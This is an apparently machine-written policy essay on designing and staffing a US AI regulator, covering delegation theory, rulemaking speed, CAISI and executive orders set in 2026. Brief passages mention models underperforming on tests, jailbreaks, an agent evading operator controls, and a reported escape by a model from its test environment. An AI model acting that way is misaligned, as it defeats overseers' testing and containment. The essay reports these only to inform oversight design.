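# Designing and staffing an independent AI regulator: statutory discretion, technical expertise and public pay

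## What an AI regulator would do, and what the United States has now

An AI regulator is a government body with legal authority over the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Depending on the law that creates it, it might test models before release, write safety rules, inspect companies, and fine companies that break the rules or stop their releases. In early December 2026 the United States had no such body. It had a testing centre in the Commerce Department, some presidential orders, a voluntary accord between the president and six company leaders, and a White House task force. Several bills in Congress would create a regulator, but none had become law.

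Designing an AI regulator is hard partly because the technology changes much faster than the law. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, release new ones every few months, and a new model can have a dangerous ability that the previous one lacked, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Congress often leaves a statute unchanged for decades. Also, most of the people who understand these models well enough to judge them work for the companies that the regulator would oversee.

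### How a regulator gets its authority

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most of the food Americans buy, is an agency, meaning a government body that carries out a statute. A statute is a law that only the legislature can pass or change. The FDA carries out the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in 1938 and which forbids the sale of "adulterated" food. The act does not list every germ or every safe canning temperature. Congress left those decisions to the FDA. Lawyers call this delegation, and the range of choices Congress left open is the agency's discretion.

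The FDA uses that discretion to issue rules and orders. A rule binds a whole industry. Vegetable canners, for example, must follow FDA rules on heat treatment, which exist to prevent botulism. Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments, a procedure known as rulemaking. An order binds one party, as when the FDA ordered Triangle Pharmanaturals in 2018 to recall its products containing kratom, a plant that people take as a supplement, because of salmonella. The inspectors' wages come largely from an appropriation, money that Congress votes, normally each year. If Congress votes too little, the rules stay in force but the FDA has fewer inspectors to check that canneries follow them.

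An executive order, unlike an agency's order, is a president's written instruction to officials of the executive branch. It cannot put a new duty on a private company unless a statute already lets the president or an agency impose that duty, and the next president can revoke it. One part of President Joe Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), had real force over companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to have the Commerce Department require developers of the largest models to report on their safety testing. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

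A regulator needs legal power, technical expertise and discretion, and lacking any one of them causes a different kind of failure. The FDA's history shows what happens without legal power. Until 2011, the agency could request a recall of most foods but could not order one. Companies usually agreed, but an agency that can only make requests depends on a company's consent even when a recall would cost the company the most. Congress granted the power to order these recalls 73 years after passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

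An agency's expertise is harder to see from outside than its legal power. An agency with full legal power but no staff who can evaluate a model has to take the developer's word for what the model can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), directs security agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the score above which a model needs special handling. The agencies need people who can write those tests, notice when a model is doing worse than it could, and judge whether a given score means danger. Officials who cannot do this will either approve models without proper scrutiny or block them for bad reasons, and American courts tend to strike down decisions that an agency cannot explain.

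A regulator needs discretion over which dangers it acts on and which models it covers. If Congress had written the hacking tests of mid-2026 into a statute, the agency would have had no authority to act on other kinds of danger, and it might have spent years policing models that everyone had come to regard as ordinary. People disagree about discretion more than about the other two requirements, because it also lets an agency overreach or favour one company over another.

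### CAISI, a testing body without a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the United States has to a regulator's technical staff. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, days after Biden's order, as the US AI Safety Institute. The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute's job was to work out how to test advanced models and to publish safety guidance. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before and after release.

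Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title, and changed its mandate somewhat. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its job was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign systems. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still uses "CAISI".

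No act of Congress created CAISI or gave it duties of its own. It exists because NIST and the Commerce Department exist, and Lutnick could change its purpose by announcement. It can test a model that a company chooses to provide. It has no power to demand one, or to hold up a release if the results are alarming. (One of the December bills would let it require limits on how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, which gives some idea of how far the present body is from the one that a few legislators want.)

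Even within the executive branch, CAISI is not clearly in charge of testing, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The security agencies must consult several officials about the arrangements, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST.

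### The September order, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order and, separately, an accord with the heads of AI companies. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order puts no duty on developers.

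*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some were already doing part of this or had promised to.

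American public companies follow much the same scheme for their accounts, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires their controls and audit committees, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. No comparable law supports the AI accord. Trump called it "morally binding". The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding", which is more accurate legally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it has statutory power to act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deception in privacy cases. But it is doubtful whether a promise as loosely worded as "robust internal controls" could support such a case.

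On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to follow up the accord, led by Jay Clayton. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

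The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should deal with the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In December the Force and the companies agreed on the 31st as the deadline for hiring the auditors.

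The Force's leaders have spoken like regulators. In the week of that first meeting, they warned companies against delayed notification and said "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but a charter cannot create a penalty for either. Ferguson can open an FTC investigation because Congress gave the FTC that power, and he could do so without the Force. The Force adds access to the president, which companies have good reason to take seriously, but it does not create a legal duty.

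So neither the September order, the accord nor the Force's charter legally binds developers. Developers must still follow ordinary law, including the computer crime statutes that Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to enforce against people who use AI for hacking. Some states also have their own laws on frontier models.

### The case for cooperation

The administration has given fairly consistent reasons for stopping short of regulation. The June order attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the same order, lists the removal of onerous rules among the president's achievements. On the day of the accord, Trump also cited the race with China, in which he said there would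 be no "second place", and argued that companies "understand that they have to self-police". His supporters could cite OpenAI as an example, since it had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before.

Speed is another advantage of cooperation. Trump signed the June order on the 2nd and gave officials 60 days to design a testing framework with the companies, and they finished at about the deadline. Companies were talking to the security agencies within one summer, whereas most measures in the strictest of the December bills would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

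The critics whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed doubt that the voluntary accord will hold. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI models and questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Pascal's objection seems harder to answer. A company might sincerely want to be careful but limit its precautions to keep up with a rival's releases, and a voluntary accord does nothing to restrain a rival that has not signed or that stops complying. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

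### Whether the government already approves releases

On paper, the government does not approve AI models. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and "collaborate" with officials in choosing those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

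Press accounts describe firmer government control than a voluntary review. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to a July CNBC story that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases. In August, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while officials completed the framework, and that two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model had been shut down. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would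 be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

Both sides could be telling the truth, because an official who never signs an approval can still strongly influence a release if the developer thinks it unwise to proceed without informal approval. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues write that a December bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That description is probably fair for the few companies with the strongest closed models, but it does not fit the rest of the industry. The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it too. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people,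 so the strength of the pressure in any one case is uncertain.

The legal basis for compulsory approval is less clear than the practice. Executive Order 14409 cannot provide one, since section 3(c) rules out reading it that way, but that clause limits only what section 3 authorises. The government has other statutory powers, for example over exports and its own purchases. An official could use those powers, or rely on a company's awareness of them. The Mythos shutdown may have rested on such a power.

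This uncertainty creates practical problems for developers. CBS News reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models it covers and who has access to it. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and officials to disagree about what counts as "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, the test for whether a model falls under the scheme. A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no published standard to cite and perhaps no formal decision to challenge. It also can't sue under the June order, which ends with the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

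## Deciding whether Congress or an agency should write the rules

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a statute, but it would have to decide how much of the detail to write itself. It could list the tests a model must pass and the scores that count as dangerous, or it could tell an agency which harms to prevent and let the agency's staff choose the tests and scores. Congress has faced the same choice over food, aircraft and financial markets. Political scientists have a fairly simple model of when a legislature gains by delegating.

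### A model of delegation

The standard version comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's 1999 book *Delegating Powers*. Policy outcomes are points on a line, and Congress wants the outcome to be 0. For AI, points below 0 could stand for too little caution and points above it for too much. The outcome depends on the policy that the government adopts and on a shock, which stands for everything Congress can't foresee when it passes the statute:

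outcome = policy + shock

A shock might be a new ability that makes existing safeguards too weak, or a technical fix that makes them unnecessary. Shocks average zero and have variance s², so s² measures how unpredictable the subject is. Congress's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so a distance of 1 gives a loss of 1 and a distance of 3 gives a loss of 9.

If Congress writes a fixed rule, it does best to set the policy at 0, because it doesn't know which way the shock will go. The outcome then equals the shock, and Congress's average loss is s².

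An agency chooses its policy later, when its staff can foresee part of the shock. Call the share of the variance that they can foresee k, where 0 means they know no more than Congress did and 1 means they foresee everything. They adjust the policy to cancel the part they foresee, which leaves (1 − k)s². But the staff also want a somewhat different outcome from the one Congress wants, at a distance b from 0, and they steer towards it. Congress's average loss from delegating is therefore:

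b² + (1 − k)s²

Delegation is better than the fixed rule when b² < k·s², meaning that the loss from the agency's bias (b²) is smaller than the uncertainty its expertise removes (k·s²).

Suppose s² is 9 and b is 2. Congress's average loss under the fixed rule is 9. If the agency's staff can foresee 80% of the variance, the average loss from delegating is 4 from their bias plus 1.8 from the shocks they miss, or 5.8, so Congress should delegate. If they can foresee only 30%, the loss is 4 plus 6.3, or 10.3, and Congress should keep the fixed rule. The two options are equal when k, the share of the variance staff can foresee, is about 0.44.

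Giving discretion to staff with no expertise is worse than a fixed rule (an average loss of 13 rather than 9 in this example), because the staff pursue their own aims and don't correct for shocks. If the statute fixes the policy at 0, the average loss stays at 9 however expert the staff are, because they can't respond to a shock even if they see it coming. CAISI is close to that position because it has testers but no powers, although companies and other officials can still act on its results.

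The direction of the bias does not affect the calculation. Officials who want much more caution than Congress does are as bad for Congress as officials who have adopted the companies' views, if the two groups' biases are equally far from 0.

Congress can also grant limited discretion by setting a range within which the agency must choose. Suppose the shock is either +3 or −3, with equal chances, and the staff can foresee it perfectly. With no limit, they always steer the outcome to 2 by setting the policy at −1 or 5, and Congress loses 4. If the statute forbids any policy above 3, they still choose −1 when the shock is +3, but when it is −3 they have to stop at 3, which puts the outcome where Congress wants it. The average loss falls to 2. However, Congress needs a fair idea of how large the shocks will be, because the same limit would keep the agency from responding properly to a shock of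 −6.

The choice between Congress and an agency can differ between parts of the same law. If s² is only 1 and b is still 2, no amount of expertise justifies delegating. A duty to report serious accidents, or protection for employees who report violations, would need little revision from one generation of models to the next, so Congress could reasonably write those provisions in full. It is much harder to predict which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

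Nobody has measured b, k or s² for AI, so the model can't settle whether Congress should delegate, but it does show what someone has to believe to favour delegation. Squaring the loss makes Congress averse to risk, though *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) showed that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on that. Many more depend on the assumption that the uncertainty is the same whichever policy the government picks, so that an expert who has worked out the shock can hit any target. That seems doubtful for AI. Officials might know very well what happens when they require a test they have used for years, but have little idea what would happen if they ordered a company to stop training a model.

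### Why officials become experts

The basic model takes the staff's knowledge and bias as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, instead ask how officials gain expertise. In their model, an official decides whether to put effort into learning the subject, and later whether to stay in government or take a better-paid job outside. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy for its own sake, while the "slackers" care only about their material rewards. The legislature can't tell the two types apart or pay a bonus for learning. It can only decide how much discretion to give.

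Slackers never learn. They will leave for higher pay anyway, and the expertise is worth more inside government than outside, so they gain nothing from the effort. Zealots may learn, because expertise and discretion let them move policy towards what they want, but they have to expect to stay long enough to justify the effort. Suppose that learning takes a zealot 3 units of effort and that being able to steer policy well is worth 2 units in each of two periods. Learning then leaves the zealot 1 unit worse off if the job ends after the first period and 1 unit better off if it lasts for both. Ignoring the pay gap, a zealot needs better than even odds of keeping the job to gain from learning.

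Officials acquire expertise only if they have both discretion and reasonably secure jobs. If either is missing, the result is what Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", in which officials follow fixed instructions, learn little and soon leave. With both in place, the "zealots", officials who care about policy, learn and stay, and the legislature lets them decide more because they know more. Gailmard and Patty conclude that discretion can substitute for pay, but only for these officials.

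In this model, expertise tends to come with strong policy views, so a legislature can't get the neutral expert of civil service tradition, who masters the subject and then does whatever elected politicians want. This is a concern for an AI regulator because people who turn down a frontier developer's salary to work on AI safety for the government probably worry about AI more than the average member of Congress does. Others might take the job because they want the United States to stay ahead of China, and would lean the other way. A legislator who distrusts either group has a reason to limit the agency's discretion, but the experts will leave if the limits are too tight.

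Congress has little reason to give a new agency discretion before its staff have shown expertise, but ambitious people have little reason to join an agency without discretion. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature gives newcomers a moderate amount of discretion, since some will turn out to be zealots, and gives experienced experts at least as much and generally more. Congress could imitate this by letting a regulator start with testing and reporting rules and later adding the power to stop releases, but that would require a second law, which Congress might never pass.

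Gailmard and Patty's theory fits AI imperfectly because it explains skills that are at least partly specific to government, such as knowing how to write a rule that a court will uphold. Many of the skills an AI regulator needs, such as getting the best performance out of a model in a test, are worth a great deal to private employers. People will learn these skills without any help from Congress, and the difficulty is hiring and keeping those people. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this kind of model to pay and promotion, and found that the right personnel policies are quite different in agencies where expertise has private value.

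### Congress's record

The delegation model assumes that Congress writes its rule once and does not change it. If Congress could amend the statute each time AI developers produced something unexpected, it would have less need for an agency, because it could call the experts as witnesses and then vote.

Congress's record on AI gives little reason to expect that. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

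Senator Adam Schiff, who has sponsored one of the December bills, said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", and that Congress had already failed on social media. He also admitted to being "far from an expert" after four years of learning about AI from companies and researchers.

Congress sometimes moves quickly. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Few politicians wanted to oppose the bill. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, two weeks after the president declared the COVID-19 pandemic a national emergency. But the CARES Act also shows how much Congress delegates when it is in a hurry. It left many details of the Paycheck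 Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses to cover wages, to the Small Business Administration. The agency issued 30 major rules on the program in 2020 and 2021, and Congress probably could not have amended the law that many times in the same period.

Callander and Krehbiel argue that delegation matters most because it breaks gridlock in Congress. A bill usually needs more than a bare majority, because a minority of senators can block it, so a statute can stay in place long after most legislators would like to change it. In their model, where circumstances keep changing, an agency can adjust the policy without a new coalition in Congress.

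### How long rulemaking takes

Agencies can be slow too. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules from health, safety, environmental and financial regulators. The rules took about four years to complete on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, and GAO warned that it wasn't representative. Most of the agencies couldn't provide systematic data on the time and staff their rules had required.

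A larger study by the campaign group Public Citizen found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared in the government's published list of planned rules, so the averages exclude any work officials did before then.

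Agencies spend much of the time on analysis and review. Officials told GAO that complying with two older statutes took the most work. One makes agencies seek White House approval before they demand new information from the public, and the other makes them study how their rules affect small businesses. The White House also reviews most agencies' significant rules before publication. It reviewed 12 of the 16 rules GAO studied, and 10 of those changed as a result. An agency must then respond to the important points the public raises, and a careless answer can give an opponent grounds for a lawsuit.

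Legal scholars have argued for decades that these steps have "ossified" rulemaking, which Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, defines to mean that issuing a rule takes a long time and a great deal of an agency's resources. Using data on federal rules from 1950 to 1990, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found relatively weak evidence that the problem was serious or widespread. In a separate paper covering all federal agencies since 1983, Yackee and Yackee found no sign that procedures systematically hold agencies back. An earlier study of 150 EPA rules, from 1992, found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

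Pierce replied that the Yackees had no sensible standard for how long is too long. Agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines, and people who know particular agencies well think the delays do serious harm, so by those standards rulemaking is plainly too slow.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, so the Yackees may be right that procedures don't explain most of the delay, and Pierce may also be right that the delay is harmful. Data on how long rules take also leave out any that officials thought too much trouble to attempt. For an AI regulator, the length of the delay matters more than its cause, because a rule that takes two and a half years would address models several generations old by the time it came into force.

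Congress has some influence over the pace of rulemaking. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data on federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute sets a deadline. This is compatible with Pierce's point, because a deadline can speed up an agency that still misses it.

Delegation makes the first set of rules slower, because the agency can start its rulemaking only after Congress has passed the statute. If Congress created a regulator in mid-2027 and the regulator took the average time over its first major rule, the rule would appear around the end of 2029. A statute containing the same rule could have taken effect two years earlier. The advantage of an agency comes with later revisions, and it depends a lot on whether the agency can use a quicker procedure than full rulemaking.

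### Quicker procedures and what they give up

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, lets an agency skip proposing a rule and taking comments on it if the agency finds "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often do this through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. In principle, the agency then reads the comments and issues a corrected final version.

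GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules, the ones with the largest economic effects, that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 116 of these as interim final rules with no earlier proposal, many during the pandemic, and cited good cause for 82. (An older GAO review put the share of major rules without a proposal at about 35% for 2003 to 2010, but it covered more kinds of rule.) Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116. They never issued a final version of 64, so interim rules often become permanent in practice. When they did issue a final version, they nearly always discussed the comments.

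When an agency skips public comment, people lose the chance to point out mistakes before the rule binds anyone. This could matter a lot for AI, where a badly worded definition might cover thousands of harmless models or miss the dangerous ones, and the people most likely to notice work at the companies. A court can also throw out the rule if it finds the agency's reasons for haste too weak. A regulator could probably justify skipping comments after a model had helped someone attack a power grid, but it would have more trouble treating each routine release as an emergency.

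An agency can use a direct final rule for uncontroversial changes. The rule takes effect on a set date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency has to withdraw it. GAO found only 12 major direct final rules in the same 12 years, 11 of them on energy and water efficiency standards. A single company could block one by objecting, so the procedure is unsuitable for almost anything that matters to frontier developers.

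Congress can also write a quicker procedure into the statute. The CARES Act directed the Small Business Administration to skip notice and comment for the Paycheck Protection Program, and agencies cited some statute of this kind for 53 of the 116 interim rules. For a regulator that expects constant change, this is safer than relying on good cause, because the agency doesn't need to persuade a court that there is an emergency. The drawback is the same loss of outside scrutiny, which Congress would accept in advance for rules it hasn't seen.

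An agency can issue an emergency order faster than any rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash in under five months. An order like this takes effect before the companies can contest it, so the agency can do a lot of damage if it is wrong. It is also narrow, as the FAA's order applied to two versions of one aircraft and left the general safety standards unchanged. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an order to hold back or withdraw a particular model.

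Agencies can also publish guidance, which explains how they read existing law or when they plan to enforce it. Guidance needs no comment period, but it can't create a new legal duty, and officials can change it as easily as they issued it. Guidance confused chip exporters after May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had moved an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies to a different part of the regulations, and according to Holland & Knight (2026), the bureau received questions about whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, about a year after the announcement, the bureau clarified that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement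 Pause Has Limits* (2026).

### The chip-access rule of November 2026

The same bureau showed in November how fast an agency can act. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent out a large amount of computing power in this way.

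Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the timetable. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

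Three days is much shorter than two and a half years, but most of the delay had come earlier. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power wasn't an export. The government began restricting AI chips in October 2022, so the gap had been open for four years when the bureau closed it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The procedure was fast once senior officials wanted a rule, but it hadn't prompted them to seek one.

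Congress had tried to deal with the same gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 months before the bureau acted, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Yet Wiley's account shows that export controls still allowed the practice until the November rule. This is probably the best direct comparison available between the two routes for AI policy, and the agency changed the rules first despite the nearly unanimous House vote.

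A new AI regulator wouldn't automatically be able to do the same. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments first, and from the usual provisions for review in court. Lawmakers accept these exemptions partly because export controls affect national security and foreign policy. They might not accept them for rules on what American companies may release at home.

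The rule also shows some drawbacks of acting quickly. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre arrangements were legal, and recommends that companies consider commenting on how it measures computing power. Under the ordinary procedure, the bureau would have heard those objections while the rule was still a draft.

Officials who can make rules quickly can also undo them quickly. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Less than six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the review of some chip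 exports to China, and the restrictions on remote access followed ten months later. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to events, but a company planning a data centre that will operate for ten years has good reason to prefer a statute, even a mediocre one.

The delegation model also assumes that the agency's own staff use the discretion Congress grants. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Congress had delegated the power to the Commerce Department. If other officials decide how to use that power, their bias is the one that matters, and the bureau's specialists may contribute less than Congress expected.

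### The case for leaving the choice to elected legislators

Many people object to delegation on democratic grounds. How much risk the public should bear from AI, and how much growth or scientific progress to give up for more safety, are political questions. Voters can remove a senator who gets them wrong, but not an agency's staff.

Delegation can also make it harder for voters to judge politicians. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* models a legislator who cares about both re-election and the result of a policy, and who can either set the policy or leave it to an expert official. It identifies conditions in which delegating gives the legislator "plausible deniability". For example, a member of Congress could vote for a powerful-sounding AI regulator, attack its rules when a local company complains, and attack its inaction after an accident, without ever saying how strict the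 rules should have been.

Congress could decide the political questions and leave the technical ones to the agency. The statute would specify which harms the regulator should prevent, which companies it covers and how large the penalties can be. This division helps, and courts require some of it anyway, but political and technical questions can't be fully separated. For example, someone has to decide how much a model may help with a cyberattack before the government restricts it. Measuring that help is technical work, but choosing the limit requires weighing the danger against the model's benefits to everyone else. Congress can't set that limit for abilities that don't exist yet, so the agency will have to make some of the political judgments whatever the statute says.

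Congress keeps some control after it delegates rulemaking to an agency. It can hold hearings, cut the agency's budget or change the statute. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can also reject a new rule by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, and presidents rarely agree to overturn their own administrations' rules. Congress has therefore mostly used the act in the first months after a change of president.

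The objection would be stronger if Congress were making these choices now. In 2026, White House and security officials have been influencing which models companies release, and to whom, under a framework that Congress never voted on. If a statute delegated the decision to an agency, elected legislators would at least choose the goals and limits, and their votes would be on the record. That would be more democratic control than exists now, though less than if Congress wrote every rule itself.

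The gridlock Callander and Krehbiel describe also protects an agency that goes wrong. If the regulator's aims drift away from those of Congress, because of capture, a new president or the views of its own staff, legislators need a new law to correct it, and they may be no more able to pass one than they were before. Congress should therefore worry about the agency's bias in ten years as well as when it opens. That future bias depends largely on who can appoint, direct and dismiss the people who run the agency.

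## Choosing the form of the agency and protecting its independence

If Congress delegates, it can create a new agency or expand the powers of existing ones. It must also decide how much control the president will have over the agency's leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out the main method Congress had used since the 1930s to limit that control.

### The case for a dedicated agency

Congress heard several calls for an AI agency in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May that he would form one to license the most capable systems. Two months later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the same subcommittee that AI might eventually produce most of the country's economic output and that the technology needed an overall regulator. Russell also wanted developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems wouldn't do certain things, such as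 copy themselves or break into other computers. The government would need staff who could judge those demonstrations.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023) that existing agencies depend on statutes and habits from the industrial era, and that Congress should design a new one to move faster. He and two colleagues had already proposed an agency that would work out codes of conduct with digital companies and then enforce them.

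The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, studied the FDA as a possible precedent in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It traced much of the FDA's influence to its power to keep a new drug off the market until the agency approves it. To win approval, companies spend years producing evidence that they would otherwise have little reason to collect. The details of this process are harder to copy for AI, because a drug trial tests whether one product treats one condition, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test.

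The argument that applies most directly to frontier models is that existing law leaves a gap. Most regulators gain authority when someone uses a product in their field. The FAA can examine software that flies an aircraft, but it has no authority over a company training a model that can break into computers. Some of the worst incidents could happen before there is a product. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026), a guide that CAISI wrote with two security agencies, covers incidents in which an AI agent gets past its operator's controls during training or testing without being told to. The guide recommends notifying the government, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter from the California congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce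 Secretary (Khanna 2026). No sector regulator is responsible for such incidents.

### The case for existing agencies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that the United States already had plenty of AI regulators. Several agencies can recall dangerous products, the FTC can pursue deceptive companies, and injured people can sue. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, has added that AI is too varied for one set of rules, because driving a car, trading shares and diagnosing an illness raise different problems. The agencies overseeing cars, markets and medicine, it argues, already understand those problems.

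For most uses of AI this seems right. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and a new agency that reviewed them again would add delay without knowing more about medicine. But a frontier regulator wouldn't need to review them. It would examine a few models for a few severe dangers, and the skills involved overlap more than those in the think tanks' examples. For instance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a CAISI draft guide released for comment, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. That question comes up for both hacking and biological weapons. A regulator would still need biologists and security specialists to run the tests, but it could borrow many of them.

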